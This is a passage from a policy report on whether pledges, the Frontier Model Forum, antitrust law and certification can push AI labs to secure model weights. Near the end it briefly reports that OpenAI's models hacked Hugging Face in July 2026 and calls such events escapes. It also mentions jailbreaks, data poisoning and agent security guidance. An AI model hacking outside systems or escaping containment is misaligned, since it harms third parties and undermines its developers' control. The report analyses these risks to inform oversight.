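The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists the six countries as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The ten companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing ones. They also call for technical standards and testing methods that keep pace with the models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, named three priorities: independent, public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Companies also promised shutdown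 mechanisms. Protecting weights from theft is not one of Macron's priorities, although alerts about a theft at one lab could help other labs defend themselves.

Stanciuc reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) classifies the document as a diplomatic statement. A common method for evaluating models could eventually make promises easier to compare, but so far the signatories have mostly agreed to keep working on one.

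Google, Meta and xAI, three of the labs that OpenAI and Anthropic most need to worry about, did not sign the Call. Neither did the United States or China. No Chinese company signed the 2023 commitments or the Accord either. A pledge does little to reassure a lab that fears losing its lead to a competitor that hasn't signed it.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described. It got zero if the documents were too vague or if the researchers found none.

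The three indicators for weight security are whether the company describes cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a program for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. Two others cover rewards for reporting flaws.

Wang and colleagues collected policies, technical reports, blog posts and similar documents, using an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is only about halfway between the roughly 50% expected from random guessing and perfect agreement. The team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

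The companies scored 54% on average, according to the abstract (the results section gives 53.3%). OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

Scores for weight security were much lower, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk program. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

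The 22.9% average for weight security in the results section can't be right. If 11 companies scored zero and the other five earned at most two points each, the average could be no higher than 20.8%. The 17% figure fits the company scores and implies that Google and Amazon earned one point each.

Companies that signed earlier scored higher, and the difference is greatest for model weight security. The averages in the last column are calculated from the company scores.

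| When the companies signed | Number | Average overall | Average on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 38% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 0% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% | 0% |

Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to act, so extra time probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Several of the later signatories mostly don't develop models, so protecting weights matters less to them. The scoring treats such mismatches inconsistently. Companies that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, while companies with few weights to protect got zero for not describing how they protected them.

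The 17% therefore makes frontier labs look worse than they were. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 42% on weight security, which is still low for companies whose weights are among their most valuable assets.

### Does a zero mean weak security?

The study measures what companies publish about their security, while the pledge concerns what they actually do. A company can protect its weights well without disclosing how, or publish a confident description of weak defenses.

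Companies have good reasons to keep security details secret. Describing who can access the weights, or how a company monitors its staff, could help a spy choose whom to bribe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

How much a zero reveals about a company's security depends on how often secure companies publish no evidence of it. Suppose half of all companies have strong security and 40% of those publish evidence that earns a point, while 10% of the companies with weaker security also publish enough to earn one. A zero would then lower the chance that a company is secure only from 50% to 40%, whereas a point would raise it to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why we can learn more from the five companies that earned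 points than from the 11 that didn't.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them about the reward. The average score was only 34.4%, and eight companies got zero. Some of those zeros may reflect unclear rules. Salesforce, for example, has a reward program but doesn't specify that it covers the company's AI systems. Even so, many companies seem not to have kept the fairly cheap promise on rewards, which makes it harder to assume that they quietly kept the more expensive one to protect model weights.

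Each point also shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice would stop a capable attacker. A company could earn all three points for weight security with measures that RAND would place at SL2 or SL3, without noticeably slowing its research. The study can't show whether the pledge produced costly security, because the companies didn't clearly pledge to provide it.

The scores are also old. Several labs published safety frameworks after 2024, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A company's score for weight security is based on only three indicators, so a single new document could raise it by 33 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 cover safety broadly, and the estimates that place labs around SL3 are unaudited, so neither can replace an up-to-date score for weight security. Outsiders therefore can't tell how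 much a lab has improved since 2024.

### The case for disclosure

Wang and colleagues argue that companies should publish verifiable evidence of how they keep their public promises. Otherwise the public can't distinguish a company that keeps its promise secretly from one that breaks it. Critics, customers and staff then have no definite evidence against the careless company, and the careful one gets no credit for its extra spending.

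This argument is strong, especially when applied to joint pledges, because secret compliance neither improves a lab's reputation nor reassures its rivals. It still protects the model weights, but a lab willing to protect them unobserved had little need for a pledge.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could also disclose more with little downside, since each of the three weight-security indicators was met by at least one company. A spy would learn very little from hearing that a company has an insider risk program, because any competent spy would already expect one. Anthropic maintains a web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

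Wang and colleagues criticize companies that claim to prioritize cybersecurity without offering proof, and they sometimes disagree when a company says it has met a commitment. Meta, for example, counted its public releases of information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

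They recommend that future pledges define success precisely, fit each company's role, and allow public verification, for example through a report six months after signing. The 2026 Accord brings in an outside evaluator, but it does not define success, sets the same commitments for a chipmaker as for an AI lab, and lets companies keep the results private.

### Would labs have done the same anyway?

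Even perfect information about the labs' security wouldn't show that the pledge had improved it. Wang and colleagues scored companies once, after they had signed, and did not score companies that never signed, so their study can't separate the pledge's effects from what the companies would have done anyway. The reports they recommend are partly meant to make that distinction possible.

Early signatories scored higher, but this doesn't show that the pledges improved their security. The White House first approached leading developers, which had the most valuable models to protect and the largest security teams. The researchers suspect that these companies' practices already fit the commitments. If so, they would have scored higher even without signing.

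A better test would compare how signatories' security practices changed after July 2023 with how they changed at developers that did not sign, such as Mistral. Researchers would need to know what those practices were before the pledge, and few companies had described them. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because the pledge might also have influenced companies that didn't sign it.

Across the indicators, companies seem to have done most where keeping a promise cost little or was good for business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, and Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces. All 16 also earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since each belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing information with the government, and only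 Anthropic earned one for an insider risk program. This pattern is some indirect evidence that the pledge had little effect on costly measures, though secrecy may explain part of it.

The pledge may still have had an effect. A security chief who wants money for an insider risk program can remind the chief executive of a promise made at the White House, and the public might never learn of it. But there appears to be no documented case of a lab delaying research, a release or a sale because one of the four pledges required it.

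### Norms now, laws later

Defenders of pledges can argue that even if labs don't change their behavior immediately, a pledge establishes what a responsible company does, and governments can later turn this into law. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim for something other than minimizing legal risk. Governments can also use voluntary measures to coordinate across countries with different legal systems.

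The pledges build on one another. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and the Accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a US safety framework. Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a norm becoming law, since they began as voluntary documents and are now compulsory in some places.

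It is uncertain how much of this progress the pledges caused. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the Accord's internal controls and outside audits also appear in draft state and federal rules. The companies may have promised in September what they expected lawmakers to require soon.

A pledge can also make a law less likely by giving a government a reason to wait. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If most officials share Sacks's view, the Accord could delay binding rules that might have done more for security.

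A pledge's omissions matter for the same reason. In 2023, companies at least promised, in vague terms, to protect their weights. If Congress turned the Accord into law as written, labs would have to submit to audits and contain their models, but would have no new duty to protect them from theft.

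## What can an industry body make its members do?

Executives who sign a joint pledge rarely assign anyone to check a year later whether each lab has kept it. An industry body could do this, because it has staff and a budget and can decide who belongs. Frontier labs have had one, the Frontier Model Forum, since July 2023, and three of them plan to set up another.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

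Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six were still its only members when Meserole, its executive director, testified to Congress in June 2026. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* sets out three mandates: to identify good practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Members fund it through fees, their representatives make up its board, and it doesn't lobby. The founders promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), but the Forum's current description of its governance lists only the executive director and the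 board. Any decision to punish a member would presumably fall to people who work for that member and its rivals.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop a frontier model or deploy one at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside research, take part in the Forum's workshops and help fund its work for at least three years. The most demanding condition is evidence of safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

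A company can meet all these conditions without protecting its weights to any particular level. The criteria also give the Forum no right to inspect members, check whether their reviews have ever delayed a model, or penalize those whose reviews never delay one. Many associations can expel members under their bylaws. The Forum may have such a rule, but its public documents don't describe one or any case in which it was used. As far as outsiders can tell, the Forum can reject applicants but has no power to order members to do anything.

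An industry body can advise its members. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had published technical reports and guidance on security and contributed to formal standards. The Forum's general position is that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, and that labs should start with familiar ones such as layered defenses, access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. In its guidance on AI agents, it suggests that no single agent in a high-risk setting should be able to do all three of the following: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker could use that combination to extract the data. Meserole acknowledged that tighter limits make an agent less useful and left the companies that deploy it to decide how to balance usefulness against security.

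This advice is sensible, and following it would make a lab harder to steal from, but most of it covers measures a well-run company would want anyway. Such a company would not necessarily want the isolated networks and hardware limits that the SL5 Task Force proposes, and the Forum's public criteria do not require members to plan for them.

The Forum's spending is also modest. Meserole said it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Even if the six members had split the full cost of a $10 million fund equally, each would have paid less than $600,000 a year.

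### Why members share warnings

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

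The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that the agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. A company may use what it learns only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For instance, it can use another lab's warning to fix a gap in its own systems, but not to improve a product.

Labs have reason to warn each other about attacks. Suppose a spy tries the same trick on all six members, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. If any lab that notices warns the others in time, each lab's chance of finding out rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If one member doesn't cooperate, the other five still have an 83% chance. Sending a warning takes some staff time but doesn't slow training runs.

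These numbers are invented, but members do seem to use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their systems more secure. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. It plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs.

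This is probably the Forum's most useful work, though the evidence comes from the Forum itself and doesn't show how many warnings members shared or how many attacks those warnings stopped. The agreement's main weakness is that a lab may withhold the most important warnings. A lab that has just lost its weights knows the most about how the thief got in, but telling its rivals would expose the failure. The Forum recognizes this problem, writing that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns against schemes in which sharing a warning triggers a legal duty to report. That advice should encourage candor, but it also keeps the Forum's information-sharing separate from regulators, who are best able to force a lab to fix the failures it admits.

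### Cooperation against distillation

Members have a common opponent in companies that distill their models. Bloomberg reported in April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese companies. Two months later Meserole told Congress that distillation made other cyber threats worse, because a distilled model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it once it is released openly, but described no joint action against distillation. Bloomberg's report is plausible, since distillers who open accounts under false names arguably fall within the agreement's category of threats. But there is no public evidence of how many accounts the labs have caught by sharing information.

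The labs have good reasons to work together against distillation. A distiller takes customers from the lab it copies, so the lab loses money directly. A distiller that one lab has blocked can also move on to another. If the first lab shares the payment details or query patterns that exposed the distiller, the second can look for them with little effort. Neither lab has to slow its research, and both gain politically from presenting the problem as foreign rivals copying American technology.

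The labs' interests diverge once the remedy for distillation loses them sales. Suppose they agreed to make every business customer prove its identity and accept a strict limit on queries. Each lab would be tempted to enforce the rule a little less strictly than the others to win over their annoyed customers. The distillation case is therefore good evidence that an industry body can organize cooperation that costs its members little, but weak evidence that it can organize costly security.

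### How much can a voluntary body demand?

A voluntary association can't impose requirements that cost a lab more than the value of membership minus the fees, because the lab would do better to leave. For example, if the Forum's warnings, contacts and prestige were worth $20 million a year to a lab that pays $2 million in annual fees, the Forum could demand up to $18 million a year in extra security.

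That might be enough for better staff vetting or more frequent penetration tests, but it is far too little for the highest levels of security. In the earlier example, a lab that bought the amount of security that was best for everyone would be $640 million worse off on average, which is more than any plausible stream of warnings would be worth to it.

The Forum also depends on the companies it would have to discipline. If all six members pay equal fees, expelling one would mean losing a sixth of the Forum's income, along with that company's warnings. If the Forum required measures that slowed research by several months, nonmembers such as xAI and the Chinese labs would gain ground on every member, and an expelled member would be free to move faster too.

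Inspections also create a security risk, because an inspector who checked how all six labs protect their weights would be among the most valuable people a spy could recruit. Labs could reduce this risk by keeping inspection teams small, and Anthropic has already let METR read an unredacted risk report, so outside access is possible. But a lab that doesn't want an inspection can always cite security as a reason to refuse.

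### What competition law forbids

Labs also cite competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to do. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold some agreements illegal regardless of any benefits, such as plain agreements to fix prices or limit output. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that lose a private lawsuit can owe three times the damage they caused.

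The law treats some kinds of cooperation on safety differently from others. The table shows the likely legal position of each kind in the United States, though courts have not yet decided most of these questions for AI labs.

| What rival labs might do together | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Share warnings about attackers | Low risk if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Research cheaper security | Usually lawful, with lower damages for joint ventures that notify the government |
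| Write a security standard that companies may adopt | Usually lawful if the process is fair |
| Ask Congress for a law that binds them all | Protected, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Expel members that don't meet a costly standard | Uncertain, and riskier if a lab needs membership to compete |
| Agree to slow research or hold back models | High risk without an exemption |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause competition problems. The Forum's agreement fits that description well, but Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under competition and export control law.

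Agreements to slow down are much harder to defend under antitrust law, and good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to justify a restraint on the grounds that competition itself is unsafe. Labs could argue that their case is different, for example because a joint delay makes a better product possible, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

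A lawsuit is already testing whether AI companies can legally agree to slow down. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, which the suit calls SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement largely to September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say will give subscribers less for their money. It is hard to determine whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, since companies that independently reach the same decision don't break the law.

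Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that the government should mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the labs want to keep smaller competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name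 of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The suspicion has some precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case accusing American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on how thoroughly their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Both authorities objected that cooperation on a technology with public benefits had made companies do less.

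Even so, labs can more plausibly use competition law as an excuse for not agreeing to slow down than for not working together to secure model weights. A rule requiring members to limit outgoing data in hardware doesn't set how much any member produces, even if it slows research. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust exemption suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about slowing or coordinating releases, and one of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is necessary.

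Antitrust law restricts the body's strongest sanction, expulsion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a company from a buyers' cooperative was not automatically illegal, but might be if the group controlled something the company needed to compete. Expelling a lab from the Forum would carry fairly little legal risk today, because a lab can manage without membership. The risk would be much greater if membership became so valuable that labs would pay for costly security to keep it. A fair procedure and an evident security purpose would reduce the risk, but only a statute could remove it entirely.

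### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Two American industries turned to self-regulation after disasters, with very different results. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 led electricity companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988.

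Every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included engineers on loan from other companies spent about two weeks at each plant, watched people work, and gave the plant a grade. INPO kept the grades from the public but showed every plant's grade to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade had to face colleagues who knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all.

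Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but didn't get the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure depended on the regulator, which could close a plant if the industry failed to correct it. The companies' mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would have had trouble getting insurance and would have attracted the regulator's attention, so INPO could demand a great deal before a company would want to leave.

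By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Researchers can't attribute the whole drop to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. They also can't compare members with nonmembers, because every operator joined.

Members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care and follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and running plants safely. But members assessed their own progress, and for years the association neither sent outside inspectors nor expelled companies that fell short.

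King and Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that facilities must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each company was above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large solvent refiner with a small paint maker.

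Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. The whole industry was cutting emissions, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind other companies. One explanation is that the program gave heavy polluters a respectable label without requiring them to improve. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programs and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep poor performers from joining for the label alone.

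Because companies chose whether to join, the members in this comparison may have differed from nonmembers in ways that the emissions data don't capture. Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, tried to correct for this. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that the program prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

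Both results can be true because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while neighbors breathe most of the pollution. Shared codes and advice may be enough when a company already wants the result and needs help achieving it, but they are less likely to work when most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If the same holds for frontier labs, the Forum will probably help most in preventing attacks that would cost a lab money or embarrass it, and least in preventing a quiet theft by a foreign state that uses the model against someone else.

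### Which industry do frontier labs resemble?

A disaster can't explain the difference between INPO and Responsible Care, since both followed one. The conditions in the table separate them better.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier labs in the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all competitors or peers belong | Yes | No | No |
| The body inspects its members | Yes | No | No sign of it |
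| Chief executives see how every member ranks | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| A regulator or insurer gives the body leverage | Yes | No | No |
| Members can pay for safety without losing ground to each other | Mostly | Less easily | Not for the costliest measures |

Two cases can't show which condition matters most, and the nuclear industry had all of them at once. Limited competition between members deserves more attention than it usually gets. In INPO's early years, American nuclear operators were mostly regional monopolies, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable safety costs through electricity prices. An operator that shut its plant for repairs didn't lose its customers to another operator. It could also lend engineers to inspect other companies' plants without losing a commercial advantage. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and would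 be very reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect them.

Labs have some advantages over both older industries. There are so few of them that a closed meeting of chief executives would be easy to arrange, and a lab with poor security would struggle to go unnoticed there. One lab's failure may also hurt the others to some extent. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public debate was about AI companies in general. Escapes of that kind are visible, but labs may never learn that a state has copied a competitor's weights, and if they do, some might regard it mainly as the competitor's problem. Peer pressure therefore seems more promising for improving containment than for preventing theft.

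Labs could set up inspection and ranking themselves, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be about to try. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that they hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. The idea grew out of a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a US-led body that would test models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

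The Forum's founders are planning an authority that would do more than the Forum does now. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plans, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Clear rules for carrying out those promises would fill one of the gaps in the joint pledges. But Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be in the first round of evaluations, and the founders haven't settled who can join.

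The labs modeled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they haven't said what enforcement powers it would have. FINRA can fine and expel brokers. Its power comes from a federal law that requires most firms that trade for the public to belong, and from the government agency that supervises it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes that such bodies are useful for limited tasks but can't replace public oversight. Stan reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight, and went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

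A broker expelled from FINRA can no longer do most of its business, but a lab expelled from the new authority could go on training and selling models. Expulsion would hurt the lab only if its customers, its insurers or a government required membership.

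## Could standards, certification and insurance supply the pressure?

Banks and hospitals usually ask their software suppliers for ordinary security certificates, and a frontier lab that wants their business has to provide them. The same method could push a lab into costly security if someone it depended on asked for much stronger proof.

### What the usual certificates cover

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to a mixture of outside standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST SP 800-53, according to a review that Mitch and colleagues cite in their RAND report.

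A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects the data it handles for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, but the company describes its own system and chooses the controls to meet them. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A lab can ask for a report on the service it sells and leave out the computers where it trains its next model.

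ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. To earn the certificate, a company shows an auditor that it has policies, named people in charge, and a regular process for finding and reducing the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. A company that follows the process should identify the theft of model weights as a risk, but it decides how much of that risk to accept.

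The SL5 Task Force based its draft on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, some of them very demanding. Agencies and contractors select from it according to how much damage a breach would do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the catalog, doesn't certify anyone. If a lab says it follows SP 800-53, outsiders still need to know which controls it selected and which systems they protect.

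None of these documents specifies what kind of attacker a company must be able to stop. Assessors mostly read policies, interview staff and check samples of records. They can confirm that every quarter a lab reviews its list of people with access, but they can't tell whether a foreign agency could recruit someone on the list. RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 specialists, a year and $10 million, while a SOC 2 audit typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. A lab that passes has probably closed off some easy routes for criminals, but its certificate is almost no evidence about its defenses against a state.

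### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues worked out four ways to get stronger security from labs.

With government-enforced standards, Congress would create a regulator that could inspect developers of high-risk models, send government hackers to test them, and halt their training. Fines for the worst failures might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day until the lab fixed the problem.

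If the government required authorization for federal use, it would buy only from labs it had approved. A lab would need roughly SL1 to SL3 to handle personnel data, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for Secret or Top Secret data.

With industry-led certification, a consortium would write a standard, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Labs could choose to join, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. The consortium could withdraw a lab's certificate and announce why.

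With self-regulation, labs would choose their own measures, and the government would help with intelligence about threats, test attacks and staff vetting.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
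| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Industry-led certification scores poorly because labs can stay out. Mitch and colleagues expect a consortium to keep its requirements light, since requiring costly security would drive away the labs it most needed. A lab that refused to join would risk only its reputation, and the damage would be small if its main rivals refused too. The team gives the scheme some credit because engineers may be more willing to follow rules they helped write than a regulator's checklist.

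These ratings are expert judgments based on case studies of existing US regimes (seven according to the text, but eight in a table), 17 interviews and a literature review. The team found too little public data to say which regime produces the best security. The ratings also don't fully match the details. The team gives government-enforced standards the highest rating for their security bar, but the target in that proposal is roughly SL3 to SL4, while the top tier for federal use requires SL5. The team also calls the burden of industry certification light in the summary and moderate in a later chapter.

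The case studies support independent checks more firmly. US health officials relied for years on health care companies' own assessments, and when they began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

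### How card networks made shops comply

Payment cards are the best-known case of an enforced private standard. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard's 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers in transit and restricting who can see them. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that a shop must report its compliance to its bank to keep the account that receives its card payments. Large merchants need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire and pay an approved company to scan their website for flaws.

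Enforcement in the electricity industry depends on powers that come from government, as Mitch and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same about the card industry, but card networks get their power mainly from contracts. In its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), Mastercard reserves "sole discretion to interpret and enforce" its data protection program. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* makes a shop's bank responsible for the shop's compliance, and Visa penalizes the bank if the shop doesn't comply. The bank can then pass the cost on to the shop or close its account.

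Fines achieved little at first. Visa levied $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to Finextra, but in March 2006 only about 12% of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied. Visa then offered compliant retailers lower transaction fees, as eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* recounts, and softened some of its terms as the deadline approached. After the deadline, it fined banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not complied. Visa announced that 77% of the largest merchants had shown compliance by the end of 2007. Among medium-sized merchants, the share rose from 15% to 62% in a year.

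A fine of $25,000 a month is $300,000 a year, which is small for a retailer that takes millions of card payments. The discount was worth more to merchants with higher sales, so it probably mattered more to the largest ones, as did the possibility of losing the ability to accept cards.

Organizations found it harder to stay compliant than to pass once a year. Verizon, a telecom company that also sells PCI assessments, counts how many organizations have every control in place at an interim check a few months before the annual one. Nearly all of these organizations had passed before. Verizon reports the counts in its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) and *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

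| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
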